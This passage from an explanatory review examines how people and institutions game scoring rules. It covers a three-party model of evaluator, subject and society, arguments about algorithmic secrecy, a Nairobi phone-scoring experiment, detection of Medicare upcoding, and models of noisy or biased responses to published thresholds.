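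- **Performance and ability.** A good student may sleep badly before a test, and a weak one may practise test-taking tricks.
- **The test and the evaluator's aim.** Tests rely on measurable proxies, and mismeasured labels belong here too.
- **The evaluator's aim and society's.** The evaluator may care about a different property and design a test that is better at measuring that one.

Each state is either in or out of each of the four sets, which gives 2⁴ = 16 classes. Different gaps can put a state in the same class. For example, a bad night and a badly designed test can both put a state in I_e but outside P, so the class alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

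### A candidate who learns golf

The paper's main example, which is deliberately exaggerated, is a law firm that interviews candidates over a round of golf. The firm prefers golfers because golf is associated with an affluent upbringing, while society wants competent lawyers. The table adapts the paper's eight cases, which leave out R.

| Strong lawyer (I_s)? | Grew up with golf (I_e)? | Passes (P)? | What happened |
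|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She did well in the interview |
| Yes | Yes | No | She was ill on the day |
| Yes | No | Yes | She learned golf at law school |
| Yes | No | No | She had few chances to network |
| No | Yes | Yes | She networked over golf |
| No | Yes | No | She failed a drug test |
| No | No | Yes | She lied about her experience |
| No | No | No | She did badly in the interview |

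Including R would split each row in two. For example, a strong candidate whose law school offers no golf lessons may be unable to reach any state that passes.

The candidate who learned golf at law school has gamed the firm's criterion, because she can play without having the background the firm wants. But she is a strong lawyer, so hiring her serves society. To see how she counts in a two-party model, suppose 100 candidates apply and half of them are strong lawyers. In each half, 30 grew up with golf and 20 didn't. The firm hires everyone who is at ease on a golf course.

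| | Hired | Wrong by the firm's aim | Wrong by society's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes lessons | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| The 20 strong non-golfers take lessons | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| All 40 non-golfers take lessons | 100 | 40 | 50 |

In a two-party model that uses the firm's aim as the label, the 20 strong candidates who took lessons count as errors. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold, for instance by requiring a level of golf that takes years to reach. The firm then hires 60 people again and makes no errors by its own standard, but the errors by society's standard rise from 30 to 50.

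Lessons help society here because each strong candidate who takes them removes one disagreement between the firm and society, but the benefit disappears if weak candidates are just as likely to take them. When all 40 non-golfers learn to play, the firm gains 20 strong lawyers and 20 weak ones, and society is no better off.

### When the evaluator and the subject agree

Grade inflation is the opposite case. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 US colleges in which A grades rose from 15% of all letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students want high grades for their job applications. Universities benefit when their graduates find jobs and their alumni donate, and teachers who grade generously get better student evaluations.

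Suppose students' work hasn't changed since 1960 and society still wants the 1960 standard, though both assumptions are open to dispute. Then 28 of every 100 grades are As that society wouldn't have given. The university is willing to call that work excellent, so it makes no errors by its own standard. The social burden is low too, since an A takes less effort than it used to. Grade inflation looks like a success on both measures, even though employers can't easily tell graduates apart and students have less reason to excel. Laufer and colleagues note that academics and universities still argue about how serious these harms are.

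An evaluator can also break the rules. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, runners competed on a springy track designed to make them faster. Organisers of athletics meetings like to host world records, but World Athletics, the governing body, limits how springy a track may be. If the organiser is the evaluator and World Athletics represents society, a runner who set a record on a track that broke those limits would have a state in P, R and I_e but not in I_s, even though she had done nothing wrong.

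The governing body also likes records, because they bring publicity, so it may need an overseer of its own. Laufer and colleagues see no reason to limit the analysis to three parties.

### Judging the person who games

Definitions of gaming usually take the evaluator's target as given, which puts the moral burden on the person being evaluated. Laufer and colleagues argue that how we judge her should depend on how we judge the evaluator. If the evaluator didn't design its rules in good faith, gaming them may be justified, and she may not be solely responsible for it.

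The sixteen classes don't determine when this excuse applies. A strong candidate who lies about having played golf since childhood is in the same class as one who takes lessons, unless I_s excludes states that people reach by lying. Bad faith is also hard to prove. If a test passes the wrong people, the cause may be honest measurement error or a hidden aim, and an institution can claim error to conceal its aim. Laufer and colleagues give the example of "holistic review" in college admissions, which is vague enough to allow favours to friends of trustees.

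### What the three-party model leaves open

The model classifies situations, but it has no cost function beyond the budget of effort and no payoffs for the evaluator, so it can't predict which passing state a candidate will choose or which test a firm will design. It doesn't yield an optimal rule, only a criterion for a good test: any state people are likely to reach should pass if and only if society values it. Laufer and colleagues say that the model can't resolve the ethical questions, and they offer it as a starting point for analysis.

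A more serious difficulty is that "society" has no single set of aims. The paper acknowledges this and defines society broadly, as either a regulator with authority over the evaluator or public values that no organisation enforces. It leaves separating the values combined in I_s to future work. The broad definition makes the model widely applicable but leaves I_s, its most important input, undetermined. For example, employers may want grades that rank graduates, while parents may want grades that encourage their children, and whoever specifies I_s decides which institutions count as misaligned.

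Leaving society out of the model can also be reasonable. Many institutions have legitimate aims. A lender that looks for solvent borrowers wants much the same thing as a banking regulator, and if I_e and I_s coincide, the third player adds nothing. Researchers can also solve a model with one stated objective, and others can check the solution. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, for example, find that the overall pattern of responses depends only on the relative cost and effectiveness of manipulation and improvement, while the threshold only moves the points at which people switch. Researchers could test this prediction, and the three-party model makes none of this kind.

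Researchers still build two-party models. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a firm's first rule affects how hard it will be for later applicants to respond, but the only players are the firm and its applicants. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for choosing audits that nearly maximise social welfare, which it defines as the sum of the utilities of the principal and the agents. This definition leaves out everyone else, so if the principal is a university and the agents are its students, grade inflation could raise social welfare as defined.

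Even a model with a separate measure for society may not allow for a misaligned evaluator. In Xie and Zhang's model, the decision-maker tries to predict the same qualifications that society wants people to improve, so the model doesn't cover a firm that selects for something else, such as playing golf.

### Formal models with a third interest

Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021), in *Strategic Ranking*, show that a model can have three separate interests and still have a solution. A school admits a fixed share of its applicants by rank. An applicant's score is her skill multiplied by a factor that grows with her effort, and effort is costly. The three interests are:

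- the school's, which is the scores of the applicants it admits
- society's, which is the scores of all applicants, because higher scores go with higher productivity
- the applicants', which is their chance of admission minus the cost of their effort

Applicants compete for places, so nobody gains an advantage when they all make the same effort. In equilibrium, each has the same chance of admission as if nobody had made any effort.

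For example, suppose the school has places for a fifth of its applicants. Skill is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and an applicant who exerts effort e scores their skill times 1 + e. Effort lowers the applicant's payoff by e², and admission raises it by 1. If the school admits the top fifth, an applicant just below the cut-off would exert effort of up to 1 to overtake someone above it, so everyone above the cut-off has to score 3.6 to stay there. If the school instead holds a lottery among the top two fifths, a place in the lottery is worth half as much as admission, and a score of 2.73 is enough to secure one.

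| Who gets the places | Average score of those admitted | Average score of all applicants | Average applicant welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top fifth | 3.60 | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Half of the top two fifths, by lottery | 2.73 | 1.87 | 0.09 |
| A fifth of all applicants, by lottery | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 |

Each party prefers a different row. The school prefers to admit the top fifth. Society does slightly better with a lottery among the top two fifths, because twice as many people make an effort, though each makes a smaller one. Applicants prefer a lottery among everybody, since they then make no effort.

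Liu, Garg and Borgs also find that when some groups have fewer resources, policies that raise the school's utility widen the welfare gap between groups and reduce the disadvantaged group's chance of admission. Their measure of society's interest assumes that effort is productive. If applicants spent the effort on test-taking tricks, society would gain nothing from higher scores.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) includes as a player a regulator who oversees a lender. The lender's scoring rule may reflect preferences that differ from the regulator's, and the regulator chooses what information to obtain about that rule. The paper treats each dimension of the scoring rule as a separate hidden action, so the lender corresponds to the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and the regulator to the employer.

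### Gaming as an argument for secrecy

Institutions often refuse to explain their rules because, they say, people would game them. The US tax authority, the IRS, keeps secret the scores it uses to choose which returns to audit, and credit bureaus protect their formulas with a similar argument. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, examine this argument as legal scholars. They conclude that disclosure creates a serious risk of harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

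- The rule relies on proxies that are only loosely tied to the ideal criterion for the decision.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing those features is worth the cost.
- The change improves the proxy without making the person more deserving.

They expect these conditions to occur together only rarely. They think complex algorithms are especially hard to game because people would have to coordinate changes to many features. Their argument rests on reasoning and examples, so it doesn't establish how often disclosure leads to gaming in practice.

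Some responses to disclosure are real improvements, as when a borrower starts to pay her debts on time. Others correct for an error in the rule. Suppose a parole board wants to keep only violent prisoners in prison but uses an algorithm that predicts re-arrest for any offence. A nonviolent prisoner with a drug addiction, who is likely to be arrested again, hides the addiction and gets parole. The board's decision is right by its own ideal criterion even though the algorithm's prediction is wrong.

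Cofone and Strandburg aren't entirely consistent about whose criterion matters. They define socially undesirable gaming as behaviour that makes a proxy less informative about the decision-maker's underlying goals. By that definition, golf lessons are undesirable because they make golf a worse guide to a candidate's background. But they also say that gaming can benefit society if a rule relies on stereotypes about race or gender, which would excuse many students who take lessons. Separating I_e from I_s removes the inconsistency, since the lessons can help society even though they obscure what the firm wants to know.

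They also argue that institutions should generally disclose the outcome an algorithm predicts, because people can't control how well that outcome represents the ideal criterion. The borrower who pays her instalments with borrowed money is a counterexample, although keeping the outcome secret wouldn't stop her.

Decision-makers have reasons to exaggerate the danger of gaming. Secrecy can hide bias or a cheap, inaccurate proxy, and the excuse becomes more plausible as the proxy gets weaker. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg recalls a feeling that the gaming argument was sometimes "being used as an excuse" to avoid a debate about trade secrecy. An institution can often choose a better proxy instead of keeping a weak one secret. A software company that screens applicants by their magazine subscriptions has good reason to fear disclosure. If it used grades in software engineering courses,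 it might benefit from publishing the rule, because applicants would have a reason to study.

In a later working draft, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, Cofone and Strandburg ask when secrecy is justified even though people could game the rule. Their answer depends on the errors the rule already makes.

| Errors of the rule | Case for secrecy |
|---|---|
| Few of either kind | Strong if people can game the rule, but they seldom can |
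| Many of both kinds | Weak, because gaming has little accuracy left to destroy and disclosure lets people correct errors |
| Many of one kind only | Depends on the decision, and on whether the errors fall mainly on one group |

For governments, the draft also distinguishes the rules people must obey from the methods officials use to enforce them. Tax law must be public, even though some people will follow its letter and defeat its purpose. The IRS has a stronger case for keeping secret how it selects returns for audit, but the draft weighs that case against the need to detect bias. For example, if the selection method singled out people in poor neighbourhoods, secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find out.

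## Evidence on how people respond to scoring rules

Cofone and Strandburg expect that people seldom game a disclosed rule, but this has to be tested with data. A few studies observe what people or organisations do when a score depends on their behaviour. They record features and decisions, but hardly ever an outcome that the response could have changed.

### A phone app that paid people for looking rich

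Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. By 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers try to work out what raises their loan limits. One con artist reportedly used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe a field experiment modelled on smartphone lending apps. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations kept them from making loans, so the app paid participants each week according to a linear score. They believe theirs is the first study to deploy a rule designed to withstand gaming and test it on people with real incentives.

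The experiment first measured how easily people could change each behaviour. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their normal phone use. In other weeks, the app paid each participant for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent in the evening. If changing a behaviour has a quadratic cost, a person who would normally do it x times a week and receives β cents each time will do it

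x + β/c

times, where c is the cost parameter for that behaviour. The random payments make it possible to estimate c.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week if each pays one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Making a call that nobody answers | 1.91 | 0.5 |

The estimates fit common sense, since texts are cheaper than calls and people have more control over what they send than what they receive. Some estimates are imprecise, though. In a simple regression, one cent per text leads to an estimated 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. People in the top tenth for gaming ability also find it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth.

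These differences affect accuracy more than the average response does. If everyone had the same costs, the institution could correct for the response, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. When costs differ, a high score may belong to a rich person or to someone who is good at gaming. The manipulation-robust rule therefore uses the weights that minimise the expected squared error after people respond, averaged over the estimated spread of costs. It usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change, but it can give them more if the people who find gaming easiest are also the ones the institution is looking for.

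In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a high income, high intelligence or some other characteristic. It randomly used either an ordinary rule, fitted to behaviour in the control weeks, or a robust one. It also randomly chose whether to reveal the rule. Participants who saw the rule received the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders. These were the two rules for income, in cents per action:

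| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The next table pools all the characteristics and gives the root mean squared difference, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristic.

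| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Forecast if participants see the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Observed, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Observed, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When participants could see the rule, the robust version's error was 11% lower than the ordinary version's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495) because there were fewer than a hundred participant-weeks for each rule. Compared with keeping the ordinary rule hidden, revealing it raised the error by 23%, and revealing the robust rule instead raised it by 9.3%.

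The model predicted the error of the revealed robust rule almost exactly but greatly overestimated the error of the ordinary rule, so participants evidently exploited the ordinary rule less than their responses to single payments had suggested. When participants saw the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, though only 17% did so to a statistically significant degree. When the rule was hidden, 61% went in the direction it penalised. For instance, people who tried to look rich without knowing the rule seem to have sent more texts, which it penalised.

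Keeping the rules secret made both of them more accurate, whereas secrecy usually makes the institution less accurate in Ghalme and colleagues' model. Qualified applicants in that model have to reach a threshold. The Kenyan payments instead rose smoothly with the score, so nobody had to change anything to receive a fair amount.

The experiment compared decisions with labels that participants could not change. Income came from a survey at enrolment and intelligence from a puzzle test, and both stayed fixed while phone use varied. Any change in phone use in response to a rule was therefore gaming by design. Some of the other targets were measures of past phone use, such as the number of texts sent in the first control week. Phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even before participants changed their behaviour, a rule that paid everyone the same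 amount would have done almost as well as one based on phone use.

Two features of the design affect how far the results apply to lending. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight held focus groups on how best to manipulate each behaviour and discussed the methods with every participant at enrolment, as they report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper. They did this to imitate what people would learn over time, but it probably made participants better at gaming the rules than new borrowers would be. The rules in the experiment also relied on preliminary cost estimates. The researchers calculate that the median rule still captured 90% of the improvement they would expect from the final estimates.

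An institution that can't run weeks of experiments might ask people to guess the costs instead. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) surveyed 171 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, the paper's August 2026 online appendix reports a forecast error of $3.64 for a revealed income rule with guessed costs, compared with $3.59 with measured costs and $3.88 for an ordinary rule. The guesses did not help for intelligence. All of these are forecasts from the estimated model, which had overstated the damage to ordinary rules, so the benefit of guessing may be smaller in practice.

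### Finding who games most in Medicare claims

The Nairobi researchers controlled when the incentives began, so they could first observe people's normal behaviour. In most settings the incentive has existed for years, and the only data come from people who already respond to it.

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, pays contracted insurers more for customers with more diagnoses. Insurers can therefore gain by reporting illnesses that patients don't have, an illegal practice known as upcoding that costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, ask how an auditor could tell which organisations do this most. They assume that an insurer whose customers have a true rate of illness d* reports the rate d that maximises

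R(d) − λ·c(d − d*)

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggeration and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. All insurers share R and c, and a low λ marks a keen gamer.

The auditor sees the reported rate d but not the true rate d*, so it cannot determine λ. Suppose the payment R(d) equals d and the cost c is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then reports d = d* + 1/(2λ). A reported rate of 10% could come from an insurer with a true rate of 5% and a λ of 10, or from one with a true rate of 9% and a λ of 50. λ would be 5 if none of the insurer's customers were ill, and infinite if the report were honest. Chang and colleagues prove that the same holds for any concave, increasing payment and any strictly convex cost. Unless the auditor knows the true rate, the data give only a lower limit for λ.

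Ranking insurers by these lower limits can misidentify which one exaggerates more. Suppose insurer A has a λ of 10 and healthy customers with a true rate of 5%, while insurer B has a λ of 30 and sicker customers with a true rate of 12%. A reports 10% and B reports 13.7%. The lower limits on λ are 5 for A and 3.7 for B, so B appears to exaggerate more, although it exaggerates only about a third as much as A.

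A fair comparison is between A's reports on its customers and what B would have reported about the same people. B would have reported 6.7%, which is less than A's 10%, so A games more. Chang and colleagues prove that this comparison always ranks two insurers correctly under their assumptions. Nobody observes what B would have reported, but an auditor can estimate it from B's reports on similar people. Detecting gaming then becomes a standard causal problem in which the insurer is the "treatment". The estimate requires that the insurers have overlapping kinds of customers and that the data contain everything that affects both who insures a person and how ill she is.

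In simulated data that met these conditions, with 20 organisations and 500 people in each, the best causal method found 86% of the five worst offenders within seven audits, compared with 52% for a method that looks for outliers. The organisations in that data had quite different customers. When customers were alike across organisations, the causal method had no advantage, because the raw reports were already comparable.

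Private insurers' claims aren't widely available, so the real-data study used claims from doctors, hospitals and other providers whom Medicare pays directly. It covered 37,893 people and treated each US state as one organisation. The method compared how often providers in each state diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, after adjusting for people's demographics and 2018 diagnoses.

No list of true offenders exists, so Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health system. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which earlier researchers suspected of driving upcoding. The strongest (0.29, p = 0.036) was with the share of outpatient physical and speech therapy providers that are for-profit. The next strongest (0.27, p = 0.053) was with the ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals.

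This is weak support because only one positive correlation passed the usual 5% test. If the ranking had nothing to do with any of the 104 statistics, about five would still pass by chance, two or three of them with a positive sign, though this count is rough because the statistics overlap. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that most of the correlations aren't significant.

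A larger problem for separating gaming from improvement is that the model attributes every remaining difference between states to gaming. If doctors in one state screen more people, they will find more real diabetes. Their patients may be better off, but the extra diagnoses will be counted as upcoding in the ranking. Chang and colleagues mention quality of care as an alternative explanation. The adjustment could also hide gaming, since providers who exaggerated diagnoses in 2019 may have done so in 2018 too, which would make their patients look sicker to begin with. The study used only reported diagnoses, which are the features that providers can manipulate, and had no independent measure of who was ill.

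### People who miss the threshold

Both studies assume that people respond fairly sensibly, with some noise. The standard game makes the stronger assumption that every user knows the rule and moves exactly as far as she needs to. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) raise three objections to this assumption in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*.

Real scores don't look the way the standard game predicts. In the first loan example, a threshold of 6 leaves a fifth of all applicants at exactly 6 and nobody between 4 and 6. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to US credit scores from 2003, which show no jump at 620 and no gap below it, even though lenders commonly used 620 as the cut-off for their better rates. Restaurant ratings on Yelp also show no clear jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants can gain many customers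 from an extra half star and some post fake reviews.

Letting costs vary between people doesn't solve this, because it changes who moves but not where they stop. Letting responses be only approximately optimal spreads out the pile, but nobody who moves would stop short of the threshold, so the gap below it remains.

The credit scores could also be smooth because lenders used different cut-offs and looked at more than the score, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, or because many borrowers did not respond at all. A third example shows when the standard game does work. Before 2012, the distribution of scores on New York's high-school exit exams jumped at the pass marks because teachers, who graded the papers, raised some scores just enough to pass. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading. The teachers had known the rule and controlled the scores exactly. Students have less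 precise knowledge and control. These data again contain only scores, so they do not show what students learned.

Another objection concerns institutions that keep refitting their rule to the latest data. In the standard game, they can settle on a stable threshold, anywhere from 7 to 8 in the loan example. But Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for a broad class of one-feature problems, no stable threshold exists if even a tiny random share of users never respond.

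Suppose a tenth of loan applicants at every score never change it, and the lender learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. With a threshold of 8, the lender sees that the applicants who stayed between 6 and 8 are all creditworthy, so it lowers the threshold to 6. Everyone else who starts between 4 and 6 then raises their score to 6, and none of them repays. The lender moves the threshold just above their new score, and they raise their scores again to meet it. This repeats until the threshold reaches about 6.95. By then, so many creditworthy applicants are also clustered at the threshold that returning to 6 looks better, and the cycle restarts. A lender that anticipated these responses would stay at 8 and accept an error of 2%.

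In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found similar problems with refitting. In one with three features, which they chose to show how badly refitting can fail, an ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting made the rule swing between two sets of weights, and the error stayed above 1,000 even after a thousand rounds. The robust rule's error was 6.9. With the costs they had measured in Nairobi, refitting did nearly as well as the robust method after about four rounds, then got worse again.

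The remaining objection is about harm to users. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider all models in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the threshold falls. Under mild further assumptions, they prove that using the standard game to set the threshold gives the highest threshold, and therefore the highest social burden, of any model in this class.

They propose a model of noisy response instead, in which each user responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule, θ + ξ, where θ is the true rule and ξ is random noise that averages zero. These users make mistakes even when the institution publishes the rule, unlike users who have to estimate a secret one. If the noise varies continuously, it smooths out the pile and the gap, and stable rules exist again, even when some users never respond.

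A simplified version of the loan example shows how noise changes the best threshold. Suppose half of the applicants aim 0.5 points too low and the other half 0.5 points too high.

| Threshold | Error if everyone aims exactly | Error if half aim low and half aim high | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 7.5% | 0 |
| 7 | 10% | 7.5% | 0.06 |
| 7.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.25 |

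A lender that expects applicants to aim exactly at the cutoff will set it at 8. If their responses are noisy, the lender will refuse many creditworthy people who stopped at 7.5. A cutoff of 6 would have produced fewer errors without burdening anyone who would repay. But a lender that expects noise and chooses 6 will have an error of 20% if applicants aim exactly.

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue on moral grounds that an institution shouldn't choose the plausible model that harms people most. That is a reasonable way to choose between equally plausible models, but the table shows that it can't replace finding out how people respond. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that an institution could estimate the size of the noise from information about individuals, without deploying any rule. Their tests use a simulated population.

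Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the Nairobi experiment as evidence that people both overshoot and undershoot, but it supports this only in part. Participants' average responses to a published score were hard to determine, and some went in the wrong direction. But the payments had no threshold for anyone to overshoot, so the experiment doesn't show how people scatter around a pass mark. Phone use also varies from week to week for reasons unrelated to any rule.

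### Misjudging which features matter

Noise that averages zero implies that people have no consistent tendency to err in one direction. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study people whose mistakes follow a pattern. In their model, a rule gives the features weights that add up to 1. Users see the weights but treat them as people often treat probabilities, making large ones smaller and small ones larger. One version uses a standard formula from psychology and economics, the Prelec function:

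p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ)

A γ of 1 means no bias, and smaller values mean more bias. If γ is 0.5 and two features have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a user who considers the heavier feature first perceives the weights as about 0.55 and 0.45.

This bias can lead her to work on the wrong feature and to stop too early. Suppose she scores 5 on both features, the pass mark is 6 and acceptance is worth 3. Each point costs 2 on the heavier feature and 1 on the lighter one. Her best response is to add 1.43 points to the heavier feature for 2.86, which is just enough to get her accepted. But with the weights she perceives, improving the lighter feature seems a less expensive way to pass. She adds 2.22 points to it for 2.22 and expects to be accepted. Her true score is only 5.67, so she is rejected despite spending the money.

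Some other users overshoot, some do nothing because they believe they already pass or can't afford to, and some spend money without realizing they already pass. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that an institution can gain or lose from these biases. It may gain because biased people are worse at gaming, but it loses if many qualified users fall short while many unqualified ones overshoot and get in.

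Ebrahimi and colleagues also ran a study in which people responded to an explained scoring rule. Participants divided a budget among features to improve, and each further step on a feature used more of it, so putting everything into one feature wasn't the best choice. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, as the model assumes. The bias was stronger when the rule had more features or less equal weights. When the weights were similar, some people put a disproportionate share of the budget into whichever feature started lower, a pattern the model doesn't include.

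These findings imply that if a lender publishes its weights so that applicants will work on the features that matter most, some will still put too much effort into those that matter least. If the heavily weighted features are the causal ones, this bias will make applicants improve less than the causal models predict. The study can't show how much less, because it measured how people divided a budget, and points on a feature affected only the score.

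### Measuring whether the outcome changed

All of this evidence concerns how features change when a rule rewards them. To tell improvement from gaming, a study must also measure how those changes affect the outcome, which it can't do if it holds the label fixed or has no label.

Suppose a market trader in the Nairobi experiment was paid for making calls, and so rang more customers and sold more goods. Her income would have risen, but the researchers compared her score with the income she had reported at enrolment, so any extra payment for looking richer would have counted as an error. Björkegren and colleagues state in the 2020 version of their paper that their model leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome, such as a student "gaming" a test by studying. They think the approach could be extended to such cases.

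The experiment already assigned incentives at random, which is the hardest part of such a study. Asking participants about their income again some months later would have shown whether those the app paid to make calls earned more than the others. A lender could likewise randomly vary what it rewards, as Harris and colleagues' method requires, and then track repayment. It would still need audits to learn whether borrowers became solvent.

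The Medicare data lack blood test results. If an auditor tested a random sample of each insurer's customers for diabetes, it could estimate the true rate d*. The difference between the reported and true rates would show how much each insurer exaggerates. Combined with known payments and costs, it would also give λ, which claims data alone cannot provide. Repeating the tests over several years could also show whether higher payments for diagnoses had led to healthier patients.
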